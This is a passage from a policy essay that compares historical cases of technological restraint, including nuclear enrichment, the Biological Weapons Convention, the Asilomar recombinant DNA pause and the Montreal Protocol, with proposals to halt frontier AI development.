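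The line between civilian and weapons use is fairly clear for nuclear technology. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium that cannot explode like a bomb, and a country can buy the fuel without owning an enrichment plant. By contrast, the same AI model might help one scientist design a drug and another make a nerve agent.

The nuclear line is less sharp when a country enriches its own uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and bombs typically use about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

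work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and natural feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste is 0.3% uranium-235, producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about 4,800 units of work. The table shows how much of that work is complete at lower enrichment levels, for the same quantity of uranium-235.

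| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Work completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5% | Power reactors | 65% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stockpile | 97% |
| 90% | Bombs | 100% |

Nearly two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is the same as the work of enriching it for reactor fuel. A plant that can fuel one large reactor provides roughly 100,000 units of enrichment work a year, enough for about 20 bombs. Inspectors at such a plant have to watch for a quick switch to bomb production, much as inspectors at an AI data centre would have to watch for training disguised as inference. But nuclear inspectors can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is, while AI inspectors have no comparable way to establish that a model is safe.

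Unlike AI, nuclear weapons were never sold to the public, so a treaty against them took no product away from households and threatened no company with a billion customers. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models released by companies in 2023 and two released by governments. Nuclear powers also reached a point where a bigger bomb had little use. The largest ever tested exploded in 1961, and later designs were smaller. AI companies see no comparable point where a more capable model would stop being useful.

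Software is also easy to copy. Khan's network had to ship heavy machinery to its customers, who then needed years to produce fissile material, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

Supporters of a halt can reply that the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and that frontier training is large and visible. Electricity use supports the claim about visibility. Modern centrifuges need around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes an average of about 28 kilowatts. That is close to the demand of the 16-chip cluster at which MIRI's inspections would begin. The 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI used for Astra would draw about 150 megawatts, more than 5,000 times as much as the enrichment. By this measure, a frontier training run would be far harder to hide than a small enrichment plant,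 and intelligence services have found enrichment plants, including one that Iran built inside a mountain.

This advantage may not last as long for AI as it did for uranium. The main US enrichment method in the early Cold War used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, and centrifuges cut that by a factor of about 50. The change took decades, which gave governments time to add export controls and strengthen inspections. At the slowest rate Barnett cites for AI, a threefold cut in compute each year, a fiftyfold reduction would take about three and a half years.

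Governments would also have to act on less evidence. Robichaud compares AI with nuclear science in the 1930s, when researchers could see that it might be dangerous but nobody had seen a mushroom cloud. Every nuclear agreement came after Hiroshima. An AI halt that worked as intended would come before any comparable disaster, so its supporters would have to persuade governments without one to point to.

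## Biological weapons and risky biological research

Governments banned biological weapons even though no biological attack was as widely known as Hiroshima. Japan had spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, but few people elsewhere knew about it. The ban is therefore a closer precedent than nuclear arms control for stopping a technology in response to a warning.

The history of biology includes two kinds of restraint that people often confuse. States have given up biological weapons and promised not to develop them in secret, which leaves them worrying about their enemies. Scientists and the agencies that fund them have also postponed experiments they considered too risky, and there a scientist's main worry is that a colleague will publish first.

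### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. Three months later, he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The military case for biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their effect depends on the weather, and they may infect the side that releases them. The United States also had little need for such weapons, because it could deter a germ attack with its thousands of nuclear warheads. Still, the weapons might well have worked. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option.

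Nixon's advisers also worried that American research might show weaker states a cheap way to kill on a mass scale, since a country that couldn't afford a nuclear programme might still be able to grow lethal bacteria. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed this argument on the White House. Renouncing biological weapons was also politically useful to Nixon, who was under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

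Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States could do without, whereas no government today thinks it has a substitute for advanced AI. But as with biological weapons, a leading country's AI research can make it easier and cheaper for others to build dangerous models.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Unlike a fixed list, this wording also covers organisms created after the treaty was written. But anyone who finds a tank of bacteria must work out what it is for before they can tell whether it breaks the treaty.

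Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Tracking quantities of material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not help much, because a small sample of germs kept legally for medical research can multiply into a large stock within days.

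### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that Moscow set up a large new programme at about the time Nixon ended the American one. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, then very new, to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains.

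Nearly 50 Soviet institutes and factories worked on biological weapons behind civilian fronts such as the agriculture ministry and the pharmaceutical organization Biopreparat. The defence ministry had five more sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating as well. In the late 1960s, American officials ran a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. In a book summarized in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Without inspectors, the United States could not convincingly show that it had stopped its germ weapons work.

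### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter administration said in early 1980 that a lethal biological agent had caused the outbreak, but some allies and independent scientists thought its evidence was weak. In 1988, Soviet doctors visited the United States with details of 96 cases, most of them supposedly intestinal. After the visit, Meselson and several colleagues thought the Soviet explanation was plausible but unproven.

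They could not visit the city until June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients had probably spent their days. It places 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at a military microbiology site. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

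Meselson and colleagues also used the map to date the exposure. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for hours that day, but it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Bad meat would not have spread in line with the wind, so the team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

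Boris Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979 and now Russia's president, had already confirmed in a newspaper interview that May that the military was responsible. He said that the KGB's head had told the defence minister to close the laboratories after the leak, but that the military had moved them to another region and carried on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992).

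Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet programme from senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old programme Russia has dismantled.

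The United States suspected the truth within a year of the leak but didn't get an admission for another twelve years. Nobody had the right to inspect the city. An AI accident inside a closed country could lead to a similar dispute in which neither the accuser nor the accused could prove its case.

### What survived the violation

The convention survived the exposure of the Soviet violation. No government now admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them. The US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, though both deny it. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many feared, and that the convention deserves much of the credit.

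It is hard to say how much the ban on biological weapons has held countries back, because most had little use for the weapons anyway, as with nuclear weapons. But the ban does make them less useful to a government that cheats. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and a government that used one would expose its own violation.

That helps explain why a treaty with no inspectors could survive such a large breach. In the terms of Gan's payoff tables, a country gained little by racing alone. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades without gaining a decisive advantage. A secret AI programme could offer much more, because its owner could use the results for research, hacking or military planning without revealing where they came from. A ban on frontier AI would therefore need stronger checks than the ban on germ weapons, and even one successful violation might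 defeat its purpose.

### Attempts to add inspections

Inspectors can sometimes expose a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found records showing that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq was defeated and under sanctions, so it had to accept intrusions that a major power would refuse.

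The convention's members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch determined cheats and might expose American companies' trade secrets and its own defensive research. Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma over inspections.

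Verification has made little progress since then. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon. Fluegel calls the convention essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

President Trump surprised those specialists in September 2025 by promising the UN an AI system that would verify compliance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant". By December, Fluegel could find no further action from Washington. He also found no expert who thought AI alone could verify compliance, though it might help search public information for signs of secret work.

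A working group set up in 2022 has been drafting a plan to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. The unresolved parts include some of the oldest disputes. Importing countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse sales, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the plan in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned language about legally binding verification.

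The group decides by consensus, so one country can block the whole plan, including the parts already agreed. It has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

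Even if members agreed on the draft, they would still have no inspectors. The draft would create one body to follow developments in science, another to help poorer members, and a further working group to discuss verification. CBW Events reports that members have not settled whether that group could even consider binding measures. An AI treaty could not work at this pace. At the rates Barnett cites, a compute threshold could become much less effective within a few years, which is less time than the current working group has spent on its draft.

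### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a modified strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, or carry genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

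In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They asked scientists only to be cautious about joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own after a colleague objected.

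About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger, but they kept a few experiments off limits. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

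The voluntary pause therefore lasted about seven months, with another sixteen before the official rules. Nobody is known to have broken it. Several conditions made that easier:

- Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them knew each other.
- Most depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing money as well as friends.
- The pause covered particular experiments and left the rest of biology alone.
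- Its organisers had promised a meeting to decide what came next.

There was also very little money in recombinant DNA yet. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, was founded in April 1976, two months before the guidelines. The following year, a university team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said they destroyed the material and started again with an approved version. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the rules became harder to follow as soon as a valuable product was at stake.

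The risks turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. This outcome supports Hanson's warning about false alarms, although the seven-month delay was at most a small mistake.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and their government was already starting to use the methods under discussion to develop weapons. An agreement among researchers could make open science safer, but it could not restrain a secret military programme.

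### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that make a virus or other pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

The dispute over risky virus research became public in 2011, when two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples, the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten continue. A new system for reviewing such projects replaced the pause in December 2017.

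A funder can stop work quickly because it only has to withhold money. But the US government could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop too, and it had no authority over those funded by other governments. Frontier AI has no equivalent public funder. The companies that sell chips and rent out data centres come closest, but they make more money when training expands.

In May 2025, President Trump went further. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing it. Meanwhile, NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis that many scientists did not consider gain-of-function research.

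Risky biological research is hard to define because no one can be sure what a mutation will do before testing it. A narrow rule misses dangerous experiments, and a broad one stops useful medical research. Critics of the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause raised a similar problem when they asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

### Germline editing and its one known breach

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, scientists said that trying this in a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited it, five of those with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it.

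In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists were appalled. His team had forged an ethics approval, and the edits were not the ones it had planned. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. By then, a third gene-edited child had been born.

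The norm had not prevented the births or led to their detection in advance. Several scientists abroad knew something of He's plans, but none of them warned the public, which learned of the births around the time he chose to announce them. The reaction afterwards was more effective. China strengthened its criminal law, and no one has confirmed another such birth.

This record is reassuring if a breach harms a few people and others can then punish the offender, but much less so if one breach could be catastrophic. Supporters of an AI halt worry about a catastrophic breach, so they can't rely on punishment after the fact.

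The norm may also face a harder test. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it says it won't attempt a pregnancy until the method is proven safe. Three medical and industry groups had called that May for a ten-year international moratorium. Biotechnology companies gave up little by joining that call, since most of them sell treatments that patients can't pass on to their children.

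### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators recognize molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops.

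In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They called on researchers not to create mirror organisms, and on funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Some of the signers had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought the first mirror cell was at least ten years away.

Stopping work on mirror bacteria is unusually easy now, because nobody has one or sells anything that requires one. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for drugs without building a whole cell. The 2025 statement on superintelligence also calls for a ban on something that does not exist yet. But the companies working towards superintelligence earn money at each step, and nobody can say at which step they should stop.

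It is too early to tell whether the restraint will last. So far, scientists have only had to give up a project that was far from completion.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The table compares the scientific pauses with frontier AI.

| Technology | Who could do the work | Money at stake | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small group of laboratories, mostly on public grants | Very little | About seven months with no known breach |
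| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Specialized virus laboratories | Mainly research grants | Three years, for US-funded work only |
| Germline editing | Many genetics and fertility laboratories | Small but growing | One known breach |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Very little | Too early to judge |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Over $700 billion of planned investment in 2026 by four firms | Company pauses of days or weeks |

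In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute argues that the superpowers agreed during the Cold War to stop a biological arms race, and that firm rules then let biotechnology flourish and produce the mRNA vaccines. Her first claim leaves out the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the agreement. Her second is stronger, because drug companies have to show regulators that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and they remain profitable and inventive. But drug regulation is a better precedent for Amodei's pacing law than for a halt.

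Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is more doubtful. It credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may manage. OpenAI and Anthropic were exceptions in 2026, though their pauses were far shorter than the biologists'.

Large training runs are harder to hide than biological work. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, could pass for a drug manufacturer, and He Jiankui needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment to edit the genes of human embryos. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, dangerous AI work will, as in biology, become small enough to hide among harmless work.

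## Other technologies, and the conditions for restraint

Companies never sold atomic bombs or plague bacteria to the public, so the history of weapons is a poor guide to restraining a profitable product. Refrigerants, power stations and seeds are closer to AI in that respect.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third.

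DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. But in September 1986 it came out in support of international limits. Limits in the US alone would have put it at a disadvantage to foreign producers, whereas a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that it was well placed to sell. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI.

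In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when joining and complying serve each member's own interests. The trade ban and the fund did much to give countries that interest.

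*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for developing countries. But the consensus and the alternatives were less complete in 1987 than they look now. Scientists did not announce the measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs until about two weeks after the signing. DuPont had said it would need around five years to bring substitutes to market, and the prospect of regulation helped to create them.

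The restraint has lasted. Every UN member joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs for their old uses has almost ended. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the cheating from air samples taken far away, but they couldn't detect a training run that way.

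### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Poison gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Governments then negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors visit declared sites, watch the destruction of stocks and investigate alleged attacks. A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, though none ever has. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

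The chemical industry helped negotiators design inspections that it would accept. For example, a company may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty to protect its trade secrets. This is a useful precedent for AI, because data centres, like chemical plants, are mostly used for legitimate work. Chemical inspectors have an easier job, though, because they know which molecules to look for.

The convention has not stopped every attack. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again, and members suspended some of its rights in 2021. Western governments also blame Russia for nerve-agent attacks on a former spy in 2018 and on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The attacks gave neither government a decisive advantage, so other members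 had little reason to rearm.

### Nuclear power

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Voters took the anti-nuclear side on all three questions, and by 1990 the country had shut its four plants. A later government planned new reactors, but in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan. These figures come from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Giorgia Meloni's government now wants to revive the industry, according to Coda Story.

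Germany also decided to leave nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the country's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in extra operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits were worth about $0.2 billion, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents. If that is roughly right, Germany's restraint lasted but did more harm than good, which supports Hanson's warning about blocking technology.

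After the late 1970s, companies in the United States started almost no nuclear reactors for more than thirty years, though no American government had decided to stop building them. Regulators had kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those of the 1960s and cost nine times as much. As fewer companies built reactors, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

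People in France heard the same news about Chernobyl and Fukushima as people elsewhere, yet the country still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. An accident can change public opinion, but whether a country then restricts the technology depends on its national politics.

### Geoengineering experiments

Some scientists want to study whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth. A British team planned to test the equipment in 2011 by pumping water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, but cancelled in 2012 after protests and a patent dispute. A Harvard team hoped to release a small amount of material from a balloon. In 2021 it called off a first flight in Sweden, which would have released nothing, because the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

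Opponents of geoengineering experiments feared the precedent more than the experiments themselves. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the climate scientist Katharine Ricke said people worry about what the experiments "will lead to next and next and next".

According to AI Impacts' companion study of geoengineering (2023), researchers had an informal taboo on the subject until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke it. Scientists had been publishing one or two papers a year, but by 2009 that had risen to more than 50. Restraint on outdoor work has lasted longer but is weakening. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor trials, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology commercially.

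### Modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Several governments had promised to block approvals until the rules were stricter. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules.

European farmers still plant only about 0.1 million hectares of genetically modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States, according to Harrison's *Efficacy of AI activism*. But Europe imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, so it has restrained the growing of these crops much more than their use. In December 2025, EU negotiators also agreed to loosen the rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

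No genetically modified crop had caused a public health disaster, but campaigners had been organizing since the 1980s, and mad cow disease had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a rough guess based on only a few hours' research on each case, and Harrison has joined AI protests.

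### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has searched for cases where people delayed or abandoned a promising technology, and has tried to work out why. He reported about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper study. He gives examples and early conclusions in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

Restraint is sometimes accidental. Mechanized sawmills came late to England because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In other cases, it is deliberate. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

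One of Maas's cases concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Others later built much of what DARPA had wanted.

Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than national self-interest would predict. Political infighting ended some projects, and concern about risk, treaties or public opinion ended a few others. He is still cautious about AI, because it lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier:

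- The abandoned technologies often needed years of work before they could earn anything, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement.
- A single institution often controlled the whole project.
- The public often disliked the technology.

The last point is less true of AI now than in 2022, as the polls and data-centre votes of 2026 indicate. The first has become a bigger obstacle since then, because AI companies earn far more.

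### AI Impacts' case studies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition, in which a case counts only if someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. This excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product. The researchers look for candidate cases, choose a promising one, then record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the restraint.

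AI Impacts has completed three studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, genetically modified crops and chemical weapons only as plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one began only after regulators had authorized several vaccines tested in the usual way. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa suggests that officials have a strong incentive to refuse approval because they get blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something useful. His explanation also applies to nuclear regulators.

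Korzekwa thinks social norms matter most, especially when a regulator can enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would be fined and would also lose its standing with doctors. Norms against reckless AI development could have a similar effect, although a taboo is harder to establish once many people have built careers in a field.

He also names the main weakness of the evidence, which is that the people who could have used a technology may not have been the ones who would gain from it. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century, but the study estimates the gain to one large country at around $10 billion, a hundredth or less of that. So no single government had a trillion-dollar incentive to use it. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so their incentive is greater.

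### Why the record is hard to read

Historians can easily miss restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves few documents. They can also mistake failure for restraint when engineers abandoned a technology that would never have worked.

Neither Maas nor AI Impacts claims to have a representative sample, so their lists can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. For example, suppose people were tempted by 1,000 workable technologies and gave up 100 of them. If records survive for 90% of the technologies they built but only 30% of those they gave up, a historian will find 810 built and 30 given up, and will conclude that people held back 3.6% of the time. If the historian also counts 60 projects that could never have worked as restraint, the rate becomes 90 out of 900, which matches the true rate of 10%, though the historian has no way of knowing that.

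People also choose the cases that suit them. Supporters of a halt mention ozone, and Hanson mentions nuclear energy. Researchers, too, have concentrated on one comparison, the nuclear one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, since it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often restraint works.

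A fair sample of attempts to restrain technology would include failures. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Scher and colleagues cite those rules as a precedent for controlling AI research, but programmers spread the code abroad anyway, and some printed it in books. Encryption is more like the software side of AI than CFCs are.

Whether a case counts as restraint can also depend on when someone judges it. The United States gave up on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, which Maas counts as restraint, but in October 2025 Russia said it had successfully flown one.

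### Nine cases and seven conditions

The table compares nine cases on seven conditions that might make restraint easier. "Low value" means the people who had to hold back gave up little money or military power. The scores are rough judgments, made with knowledge of how each case turned out.

| Case | Visible harm | Low value | Substitutes | Few actors | Chokepoint | Workable checks | Shock | Result |
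| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-total and lasting |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks since |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Ban survives, with one huge breach |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nine nuclear states |
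| US and Soviet nuclear arsenals | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Late cuts, limits now lapsed |
| Recombinant DNA pause | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Seven months, no known breach |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting, though Italy may reverse it |
| Geoengineering experiments | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Two cancelled, restraint weakening |
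| Modified crops in Europe | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little planting, but large imports |
| **Frontier AI** | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Short pauses by companies |

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so nine cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Still, the superpowers' arsenals are the only case where the technology was valuable and had no substitute, and they grew for decades before the two countries cut them. The three cases without a shock all involved technologies that offered little immediate gain to the people who held back. AI offers large immediate gains, so restraining it may require both a substitute and a shock.

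### How AI scores

The harm from AI is partly visible. AI agents have broken into companies, but the catastrophe that worries supporters of a halt is still a forecast, and experts disagree about it. Supporters can answer that governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully explained the ozone hole, though those governments could measure the hole.

Restraint is easier when a technology seems to offer little value, and AI clearly doesn't meet that condition. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it, and the US and Chinese governments both expect it to bring military advantages. Investors and governments are acting on a high estimate of its value, though someone who doubts that businesses can make use of ever stronger models might value the next one much less.

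Existing models and specialized systems could provide some of the benefits expected from frontier development. A hospital, for example, may do well with a system built for medicine. But these would not be good substitutes for a government that wants the strongest cyber weapons, or for a company whose share price depends on ever better models. DuPont could profit from selling the replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that stopped at today's models would face growing competition from cheap imitations.

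Few organizations can train a frontier model, and most are in two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts this in favour of an agreement, because cooperation is easier with fewer players. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says instead that AI involves more diverse actors than climate governance does. That seems wrong for frontier training today, since almost everyone on Earth contributes to emissions, but it could become true as training gets cheaper.

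Advanced chips are a chokepoint that governments already use. Critics expect Chinese chips and better algorithms to weaken it. That will probably happen over the next ten years, but neither removes it now.

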